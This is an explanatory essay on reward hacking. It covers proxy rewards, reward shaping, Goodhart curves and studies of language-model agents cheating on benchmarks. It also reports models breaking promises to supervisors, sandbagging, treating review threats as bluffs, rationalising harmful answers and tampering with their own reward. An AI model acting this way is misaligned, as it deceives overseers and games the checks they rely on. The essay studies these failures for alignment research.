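This result does not hold for a finite set of policies, such as the robot's fixed plans. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but still ranks some above others. The proof gradually changes the true reward and stops where two policies tie, just before their order reverses. In the example, lowering the scores of the second and third rooms together from 2 to 1.5 each makes cleaning both tie with cleaning the first room, and the proxy is still unhackable. Below 1.5, it becomes hackable. However, a neural network that outputs probabilities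 can represent a continuous range of policies, so the result for finite sets offers little reassurance in practice.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as a problem, even if training would never find it. Their example is an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also doesn't measure how much a hack reduces the true return. The theorem therefore shows that designers can't expect a guarantee from the reward alone. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before deploying it.

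### Harmless changes and the distance between rewards

Some changes to a reward function, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never alter the ranking of policies. This scaling can still affect how well a particular algorithm learns, because a policy-gradient update is proportional to the return.

Adding the same amount to the reward at every step can reverse an agent's preference when episodes differ in length. The warehouse robot's short route had a return of 6.2 and its long route 3.12. Adding 5 to every step raises the returns to 19.75 and 23.60, so the robot should now take the long route to collect more bonuses.

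Designers often want to add a bonus for progress, because a reward that arrives only at the end of a task can be hard to learn from. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe way to do this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

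When these amounts are discounted and added up over an episode, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the terminal state's potential is zero, the sum lowers the return of every route from the same start by the same amount, Φ(start). That condition matters for how an agent values an ending.

Suppose the three-step route passes through states with potentials 4, 6 and 8 before it reaches the shelf. The extra amounts are 1.4, 1.2 and −8, which change the rewards from −1, −1 and +10 to 0.4, 0.2 and 2. The return falls from 6.2 to 2.2. The long route's return also falls by 4, to −0.88, whatever potentials its other states have, so the gap between the routes stays at 3.08. The robot now gets a positive reward on its first step, but the −8 on the last step offsets the earlier additions. A plain bonus for every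 step towards the shelf has no such offset, so a robot could earn it repeatedly by stepping back and forth, much as the boat circled for power-ups.

A useful measure of distance between rewards should ignore harmless changes. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes the effect of potential-based shaping in a standard way, then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate over a chosen sample of transitions. STARC, a family of measures from 2023, also standardises and rescales rewards before comparing them. Karwowski and colleagues use a member of this family, the angle between two rewards. They represent each reward as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every combination of state and action, discard the part that can't affect any comparison between policies, and measure the angle between the remaining arrows. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank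 all policies identically.

When the cleaning robot chooses once a day among the eight possible sets of rooms, the true reward is about 18° from the 3, 1, 1 proxy and 11° from the flat one. Both proxies are hackable once the robot can randomise, but the flat one is closer to the true reward. The angles depend on the environment as well as the rewards. If the battery lasts only long enough to clean either the first room or the other two, the robot has three options, including doing nothing, and the angle between the true reward and the 3, 1, 1 proxy grows to 33°.

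### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a proxy improves the true return at first and then reduces it. Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically.

Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The points fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. Return is linear in these coordinates, so each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest. Training roughly follows the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. It can't leave the solid, so it then follows the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face. If the proxy's direction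 is less than 90° from the true reward's, the first stretch also raises the true return. After a turn, training may move in a direction that lowers it.

With the short battery, the robot's three options make the solid a triangle, and the sums are easy to follow:

| Stage of training | Nothing | First room | Other two rooms | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 2.33 |
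| Path reaches the edge | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| End of training | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 3 |

At first, both returns rise because the robot is learning not to stand idle. After that, the robot can raise the proxy return further only by trading the two smaller rooms for the first one, which lowers the true return from 3.4 to 3.

The same picture yields a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers believe that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. They should stop at the first policy π_i for which

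$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

Here η_i is the point for policy π_i, and the last term is the length of the proxy's arrow after removing the irrelevant part. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance moved, which shrinks as the path bends away from the proxy's direction. When the angle of this bend plus θ exceeds 90°, further training would lower the return under at least one reward function that the designers still think could be the true one.

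In the example, the path along the edge runs 71° from the proxy's direction. Adding θ = 33° gives 104°, so the rule stops training at the edge and keeps the true return of 3.4. Designers who wrongly believed that the proxy was within 15° of the truth would get 86°, continue training and end with a true return of 3. But if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have given a true return of 2.6 instead of 3.

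Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, random environments and branching trees. They varied the discount factor, the size of the environment and how hard the algorithm optimised, and for each true reward they built proxies at increasing distances from it. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, and a drop was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward. The stopping rule prevented the drop every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure comes from small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the drop happens in real projects. The rule also requires a trustworthy bound on θ, which someone who doesn't know the true reward can only estimate. Developers of language models limit optimisation more crudely, by penalising drift from the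 starting model, and this doesn't guarantee that the true return won't fall.

### How experts write rewards

The mistakes people make when choosing proxies follow a pattern. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They then watched 30 other people design a reward. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

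The task was a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have expressed the goal exactly with a reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and the available algorithms could learn from that reward.

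Almost all participants (97%) added something to it, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and +1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step, even though the numbers look reasonable as a ranking of situations.

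Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to this habit. While thinking aloud, 83% of participants set reward values by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. A simple, correct reward was available, so the failures didn't come from limits on what a reward can express.

Trial and error also produced rewards suited to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a larger computer experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor or learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one.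 One reward did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8. All this comes from one toy problem, which is a reason for caution about the percentages. But commercial rewards involve far more than four numbers, and their designers rarely have an exact measure of success to check against.

### How often current agents cheat

Researchers usually test language-model agents for reward hacking after training, when no reward is being computed. The tests therefore measure a tendency that training may have produced, but do not establish the model's goal.

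Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also lists rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

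Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, so small differences in score mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal calls this reward hacking, though an engineer might call it carelessness. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

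A narrower test gives firmer evidence of what an agent did. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted a folder containing the reference solution and the tests in each of 89 programming tasks. Software recorded every access to the planted files, so nobody had to judge the agent's intentions from a transcript. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. These figures are lower bounds on cheating, since an agent could also cheat in ways the software didn't track.

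They can also be read more charitably. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the solution, mentioned this in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. When the prompt warned agents against unintended solutions, half of the accesses that still occurred came in the first quarter of a run, so agents probably don't cheat only as a last resort.

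A model's rate of reward hacking means little without a description of the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated in 78% to 100% of tasks on one, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, and in at most 2% on the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder but least often on the contradictory tests.

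Reported cheating rates also depend on what is counted. The US standards agency NIST counted cases in which agents solved tasks from the security benchmark Cybench with answers found online. It reported only three for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for the other models it examined. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models, most of them newer, on 23 Cybench tasks. They counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, and included agents that searched their own test environment for the answer. When not instructed against cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and agents attempted it in 33.0% of tasks. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two of them without cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five frontier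 models it examined, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### How far instructions and better graders help

An obvious reply is that many of these agents had no clear instructions. If nobody says that looking up the answer is off limits, an agent that looks it up may have misunderstood the task. Both studies tested this by adding instructions, and the share of tasks with cheating changed as follows:

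| Study and models | No instruction | Milder instruction | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis and colleagues, average over models | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Roth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Instructions reduce cheating, with little downside on the security tasks. Honest solutions rose from 132 to 174 under the milder instruction, even though one model dropped out of that condition, and stayed at 174 under the strictest. Misunderstanding therefore explains part of the original cheating rates, but it can't explain all of them, because eight models still passed security tasks by cheating under the strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden actions and the penalty of automatic failure. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to searching the test environment.

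In the planted-folder study, the strictest instruction named the folder and told the agent not to read it. Designers can give that instruction only if they already know about the loophole. The milder warning mentioned no particular loophole, and Roth and colleagues consider it the most realistic condition. It roughly halved the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini considered in its written reasoning whether using the reference solution counted as a hack and concluded that it was valid problem-solving.

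Kouremetis and colleagues regard instructions as an easy first safeguard, but prefer to remove the opportunity to cheat by cutting off internet access, isolating the test environment and using unpublished tasks. This works for a benchmark, but an agent that needs the internet for its job has to keep its access.

Better graders improve the proxy itself. The clearest evidence that they help comes from an experiment summarised by Karwowski and colleagues, in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against reward models that imitated a fixed "gold standard" reward. Performance measured by the gold standard followed a Goodhart curve, rising and then falling. Reward models that were larger or had learned from more data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

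Catching a cheat also does little to stop other agents from copying it when they can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. When agents were later given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty.

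## The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Alex Turner, who wrote a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes an agent during training, but that the trained agent need not care about reward afterwards. Turner thinks that explaining all this cheating by saying the agents want reward misunderstands what reward does. The dispute matters for how an agent will treat its own ending, because an agent that wants reward has a reason to avoid anything that stops the reward from coming. If it wants something else, its reasons depend on what that is.

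### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. If the warehouse robot could either type a high score into the training computer or deliver a parcel with no score recorded, a reward optimiser would type the score. The definition covers only what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

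Turner illustrates the argument with a person who goes out for pizza, thinking that the shop is nearby and, later, that it is time to take a bite. The taste releases reward in the brain, which makes thoughts like these more likely in similar situations. A thought about reward would become more likely too, but only if the person had it and it helped bring about the meal. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which has no connotation of pleasure.

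Suppose a trainer presses a button that updates a robot's network whenever the robot puts litter in a bin. The network is processing litter and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen whatever helps it deal with them. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that pressing it would change its network. According to Turner, the robot has no reason to press the button, because no update has ever strengthened a plan to get updates. It may even have a reason not to, because a robot that cares about litter can predict that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and it would then leave litter on the floor.

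Turner has since corrected and narrowed the essay. It originally said that policy-gradient methods strengthen the computations that preceded the reward. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this as a general claim and said instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The REINFORCE formula supports the weaker claim, since it adjusts each weight according to how that weight affects the probability of the chosen action, whether or not the weight explains the choice. In September 2023, Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used variant. This narrower scope still includes much of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models.

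Turner argues that real agents don't meet the conditions of the convergence theorems that seem to support the textbook view that agents aim at reward. These theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return. One such algorithm, value iteration, passes the value of a distant reward back through every state that leads to it, so under its assumptions a person would have to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. A real agent has to try things to learn about them, and one that tried every available action would soon destroy itself.

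### Goals that went along with reward

Training that favours getting reward must also favour whatever always accompanies reward. In one of Turner's examples, the agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. The rewards then equally favour an agent that wants reward and one that heads for red objects.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The standard example is the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the right after the experimenters had moved the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions it alongside a 2018 pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease. The classifier learned from labelled images, so the problem isn't limited to training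 with reward.

CoinRun is weaker evidence about language models, because a small game-playing network has no concept of reward to pursue, whereas a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before its reinforcement learning begins.

Critics object that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. This refutes the inference as a general rule but leaves open how often selection produces agents that pursue what they were selected for.

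### Agents that do aim at reward

Turner's argument doesn't cover agents that plan by predicting reward. The planning version of the warehouse robot compares the rewards along each route, so it aims at reward by design. AIXI does the same, and Turner accepts that it would seize control of its reward signal if it could. Turner replies that no known training process produces agents that come closer to AIXI as they improve.

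Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches possible continuations and uses a network to judge the resulting positions. Turner argues that the network may have learned to value things that went along with winning, such as capturing pieces. Branwen replies that enough search corrects such errors because it reaches the ends of games, where the result is known, and that programs of this kind readily sacrifice pieces to make a win safer. Branwen seems right about the search. But AlphaZero considers only moves on the board, where winning and getting reward are the same thing, so it never faces the choice in Turner's definition.

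Branwen also argues that the claim fails even when limited to model-free methods, because a model-free method can train a network that learns to optimise reward for itself. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a reward for each trip on which the aisle it takes is clear. The east aisle is clear 80% of the time and the other aisle 20%, and occasionally these odds swap. A simple network with no input learns to take the east aisle. After a swap, it keeps taking the east aisle until further training changes its weights.

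A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can do better if it also receives its past rewards as input. Suppose the chance that the aisles have swapped is initially 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A blocked trip is four times as likely after a swap, so each one multiplies the odds by four. After three blocked trips in a row the odds are 64 to 99, a 39% chance, and after four they are 256 to 99, or 72%, so the best policy is to change aisles after the fourth. REINFORCE can train a network to approximate this calculation, and the network will then respond to changes in reward while its weights stay fixed.

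This shows that reward can guide a network's choices after training, even when the training method is model-free. It doesn't show that the network wants reward, because it could be using reward as evidence of which aisle is clear. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that human and animal minds use reward signals in a similar way, as evidence about an underlying quantity of value, much as they use signals from the retina as evidence about distance. An agent like this learns from reward but has no reason to manufacture it, because manufactured reward would be misleading evidence. The proposal depends on the signals being right on average. If the value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the agent learns the wrong thing.

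A further objection is that the whole development process optimises reward even if no single network does, because researchers try many algorithms and keep the ones that earn the most reward. An operator can also sample several answers from a language model and use the one that a reward model scores highest. Both points are compatible with Turner's argument, which is about what the network itself pursues, but they mean that a system can behave like a reward optimiser even when the network inside it is not one.

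### Cheating and wanting reward

Turner returned to the subject in 2025, after reward hacking had become common in language models, and argued that "reward hacking" covers two different things. A warehouse robot that leans on the pressure sensor has found an unintended way to score well, which Turner calls specification gaming. A robot that overwrites the score is trying to control the reward itself. Turner sees the cheating in current models as almost entirely specification gaming, which the 2022 essay did not address.

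Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that led a Claude model step by step towards tampering with its own reward function. The model changed the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against the idea that training readily produces models that want to control their reward. The result is less informative about models that pursue a high score by ordinary means, and Turner acknowledges that nobody had a reliable test for those.

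Turner has also given up one of the original arguments. It depended on an agent forming its main goals before it knows about reward, as children come to love their friends before they learn about the brain. Language models know the concept from the start, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward as soon as it helps. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one. The prediction would be wrong only if a trained model chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, without instructions to do so, and tried to influence the reward signal.

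### Which motivations training favours

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turn the argument about selection into a method. They ask what behaviour each possible motivation would produce and whether training would reinforce that behaviour. Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests, a few of which are wrong. An agent that wants to write correct code loses reward on the faulty tests, so training pushes somewhat against the motivation the developers intended.

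Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward. A reward-seeker does whatever it expects to score well. A schemer has some long-term goal and scores well so that developers will deploy it unchanged. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversations. All three behave alike in training, so which one develops depends on influences other than reward. A single general goal may be simpler for a network to represent, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Narrow habits take less reasoning, which favours the patchwork. Training also stops well short of perfect behaviour, so the intended motivation may survive even though it earns less reward. The method gives no probabilities, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that it leaves out how a model's reflection on its own goals might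 change them.

*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a simple mathematical model of when reward-seeking wins. In each training environment, expected reward is

$$J = p\,S_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,S_{\text{local}}$$

where *p* is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its reward. The two S terms are the average rewards of those attempts and of the rest. Training raises *p* if reasoning about reward helps, but it also improves the model's local skill at the task, which may remove the advantage.

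Suppose *p* starts at 1%, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with reasoning about reward and 40% without. If logistic curves control *p* and both success rates, as one did for the robot at the junction, the gradient on *p* is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The gradient on local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, which is 120 times as large. In a single environment, the model learns the task before reward-seeking can spread. But if the model trains in 1,000 environments, and reasoning about reward carries over to all of them while local skills don't carry over at all, the combined gradient on reward-seeking is about 2, roughly eight times the gradient on each local skill.

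The model therefore predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking, and that more variety is needed if reasoning about reward is rare at the start. It assumes that reasoning about reward helps and transfers at least as well as other skills. A sceptic would dispute these assumptions, and the essay proposes experiments on small models to check them.

### What would tell the motivations apart

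Researchers need a situation where wanting reward and wanting what was rewarded lead to different behaviour to tell which of the two an agent wants. One way is to change what the agent believes its grader rewards. An agent that wants reward should then change its behaviour to fit the new belief, without further training.

A schemer might do the same, since it also wants to score well. For that case, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer high reward for obviously bad behaviour. The expected responses are as follows:

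| What the agent wants | Grader and developers want different things | Honest offer of high reward for bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers intend | Sides with the developers | Declines |
| Reward | Sides with the grader | Accepts |
| A long-term goal, with reward as a means | Usually sides with the grader | Declines, to avoid exposure |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that an honest test works only if the agent believes the offer. If developers then train against the behaviour the test reveals, they may produce an agent that distrusts such offers, or one that cares most about staying in use and hides its motives. The essay also suggests that in ordinary use, where there may be no reward to seek, a reward-seeker might act as though it were still in training, though the essay describes this as uncertain.

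### What models write about their graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) searched this reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about grading or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. They studied checkpoints (saved copies) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

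Metagaming increased during this stage, both in alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

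Safety training then had mixed effects. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. In a test where a high score would stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance, the misaligned action in this test, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, where manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

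Written reasoning is also ambiguous. As Turner notes, a model that writes "to get higher reward" may only mean "to do well", or may be imitating what it has read about AI. It may also want reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

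*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests what a model does when reward conflicts with an instruction. The prompt tells the model what kind of number to output, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt suggests that the grader rewards an odd number instead. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when it had to decode the hint from an obscure programming language. The model sometimes still followed the hint after being told that doing so would be misaligned, or that humans would review its reasoning. In some runs it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

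This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, but a model may treat a hint in the prompt as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. In other tests, Højmark and colleagues saw models identify a grader's stated preference as a trap and choose whatever they thought would look good.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore keep the grader's preference out of the prompt. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show how an AI responds. If *R* is the share of answers that use the style, the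 measurement is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants it, leadership does not}) - R(\text{leadership wants it, grader does not})$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents need to include both preferences. If they mentioned only the grader's, a model with the goal of helping users might assume that users liked the same style.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively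 little.

They also applied the method to honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. The results were as follows:

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise: believes grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

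The belief about the grader multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A model that cared about finishing tasks, or about what its developers wanted, should have used the tool in that condition.

Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two open-weight models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader on short programming tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents were about coding style and never mentioned the hacks, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

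These experiments are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model pursue its grader's approval, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that such training instills only task-specific habits. They don't refute Turner's prediction, because the models didn't try to control the reward signal and the method can't tell whether they pursued approval for its own sake. The evidence that this pursuit grows during training comes from one run of one model, without its safety training, and mostly from short tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations.

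### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Rewarding a model for cheating can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. The change can be limited to certain contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model at Anthropic that sought reward hacks when coding but behaved well in conversation.

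One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the behaviour that the reward favours. The model can then earn the reward without disobeying anyone, and it misbehaves less in other situations. Because the reward is the same with and without the prompt, this difference supports Turner's view that a reward function doesn't by itself determine what an agent learns to pursue.

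Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested o3 on some of the evaluations from MacDiarmid and colleagues' paper and, unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, found no misaligned behaviour. Successful reward hacking had stayed very rare in the relevant part of o3's training, so their test did not closely replicate the original experiment. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their post suggests another explanation: the model often persuades itself that a misaligned action is what the developers wanted, so it may never see itself as misbehaving.

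Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, observed similar reasoning under more controlled conditions. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to follow a written constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. Then they rewarded it for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Without the constitution, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models with the constitution reached only 60% by then, but had roughly caught up by step 120. In the other, rewarding hacking raised the original model's hacking rate on one coding benchmark from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution also learned to hack.

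The constitution had more effect on how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The model without it did so before 34% of its harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded only the answers, not the reasoning, but the models still learned to produce arguments that led to the rewarded answer. An argument about the size of a weapon can lead to that answer without mentioning reward.

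## How an ending is valued when nobody specifies it

People who design a reward usually think about what the agent should do, and rarely decide what an ending should be worth to it. Training algorithms and planning formulas still need a value for the ending, usually zero. For many agents, reward therefore covers their own ending by counting it as zero reward forever, whether or not they have any concept of it. But zero is good or bad only in comparison with the other rewards, so an arbitrary choice of reward scale can decide whether an agent avoids an ending or seeks it.

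### Zero at the end of an episode

Algorithms that learn a value for each state, meaning an estimate of the return still to come, adjust it after each step towards a target *y*:

$$y = \begin{cases} r + \gamma V(s') & \text{if the episode continues} \\ r & \text{if the episode ends} \end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the reward just received and V(s′) is the estimate for the next state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a terminal state must have a value of zero because the agent takes no actions and gets no rewards there. REINFORCE needs no special rule for terminal states, because the return contains no rewards from after the run ends.

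Suppose an open lift shaft lies one step from the warehouse robot, and falling in ends the episode with only the usual −1 for the battery. A three-step delivery has a return of 6.2, but a nine-step delivery has a return of −1.39, so a robot that far from the shelf does better by falling down the shaft. If the designers add 5 to every reward, an ordinary step earns +4, and the robot does better by never finishing. Wandering forever then has a return of 40, while the three-step delivery has a return of only 19.75.

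*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) measured this effect in a simulated task where an agent balances two linked poles and earns up to 10 per step until they fall. One algorithm scored an average of 8,662. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward in training, the same algorithm scored about 36 on the original scale, or roughly four steps of balancing.

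A real robot failed in the same way. It hung from a bar and had to swing by moving its joints together. The reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if the motors drew too much current. When the value after the end was set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. It also kept overloading them when the algorithm ignored the ending and used its ordinary estimate for the last state, because the reward took no account of current. The robot learned to swing only when Kobayashi set the value after a failure lower than the ordinary estimate. Kobayashi ran only three trials of each version, but the results were consistent with the simulations.

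Kobayashi describes the zero value assigned after an ending as a wrong estimate of the reward that would have followed, and writes that subtracting a constant from the reward should in theory leave the best policy unchanged. That is true only if the agent can't affect when an episode ends. If every step gives a negative reward and falling ends the episode, falling quickly can be the best policy for the problem as stated. In that case, the algorithm may have solved the problem correctly, and the designers made the mistake by specifying the wrong problem.

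### Endings that are not final

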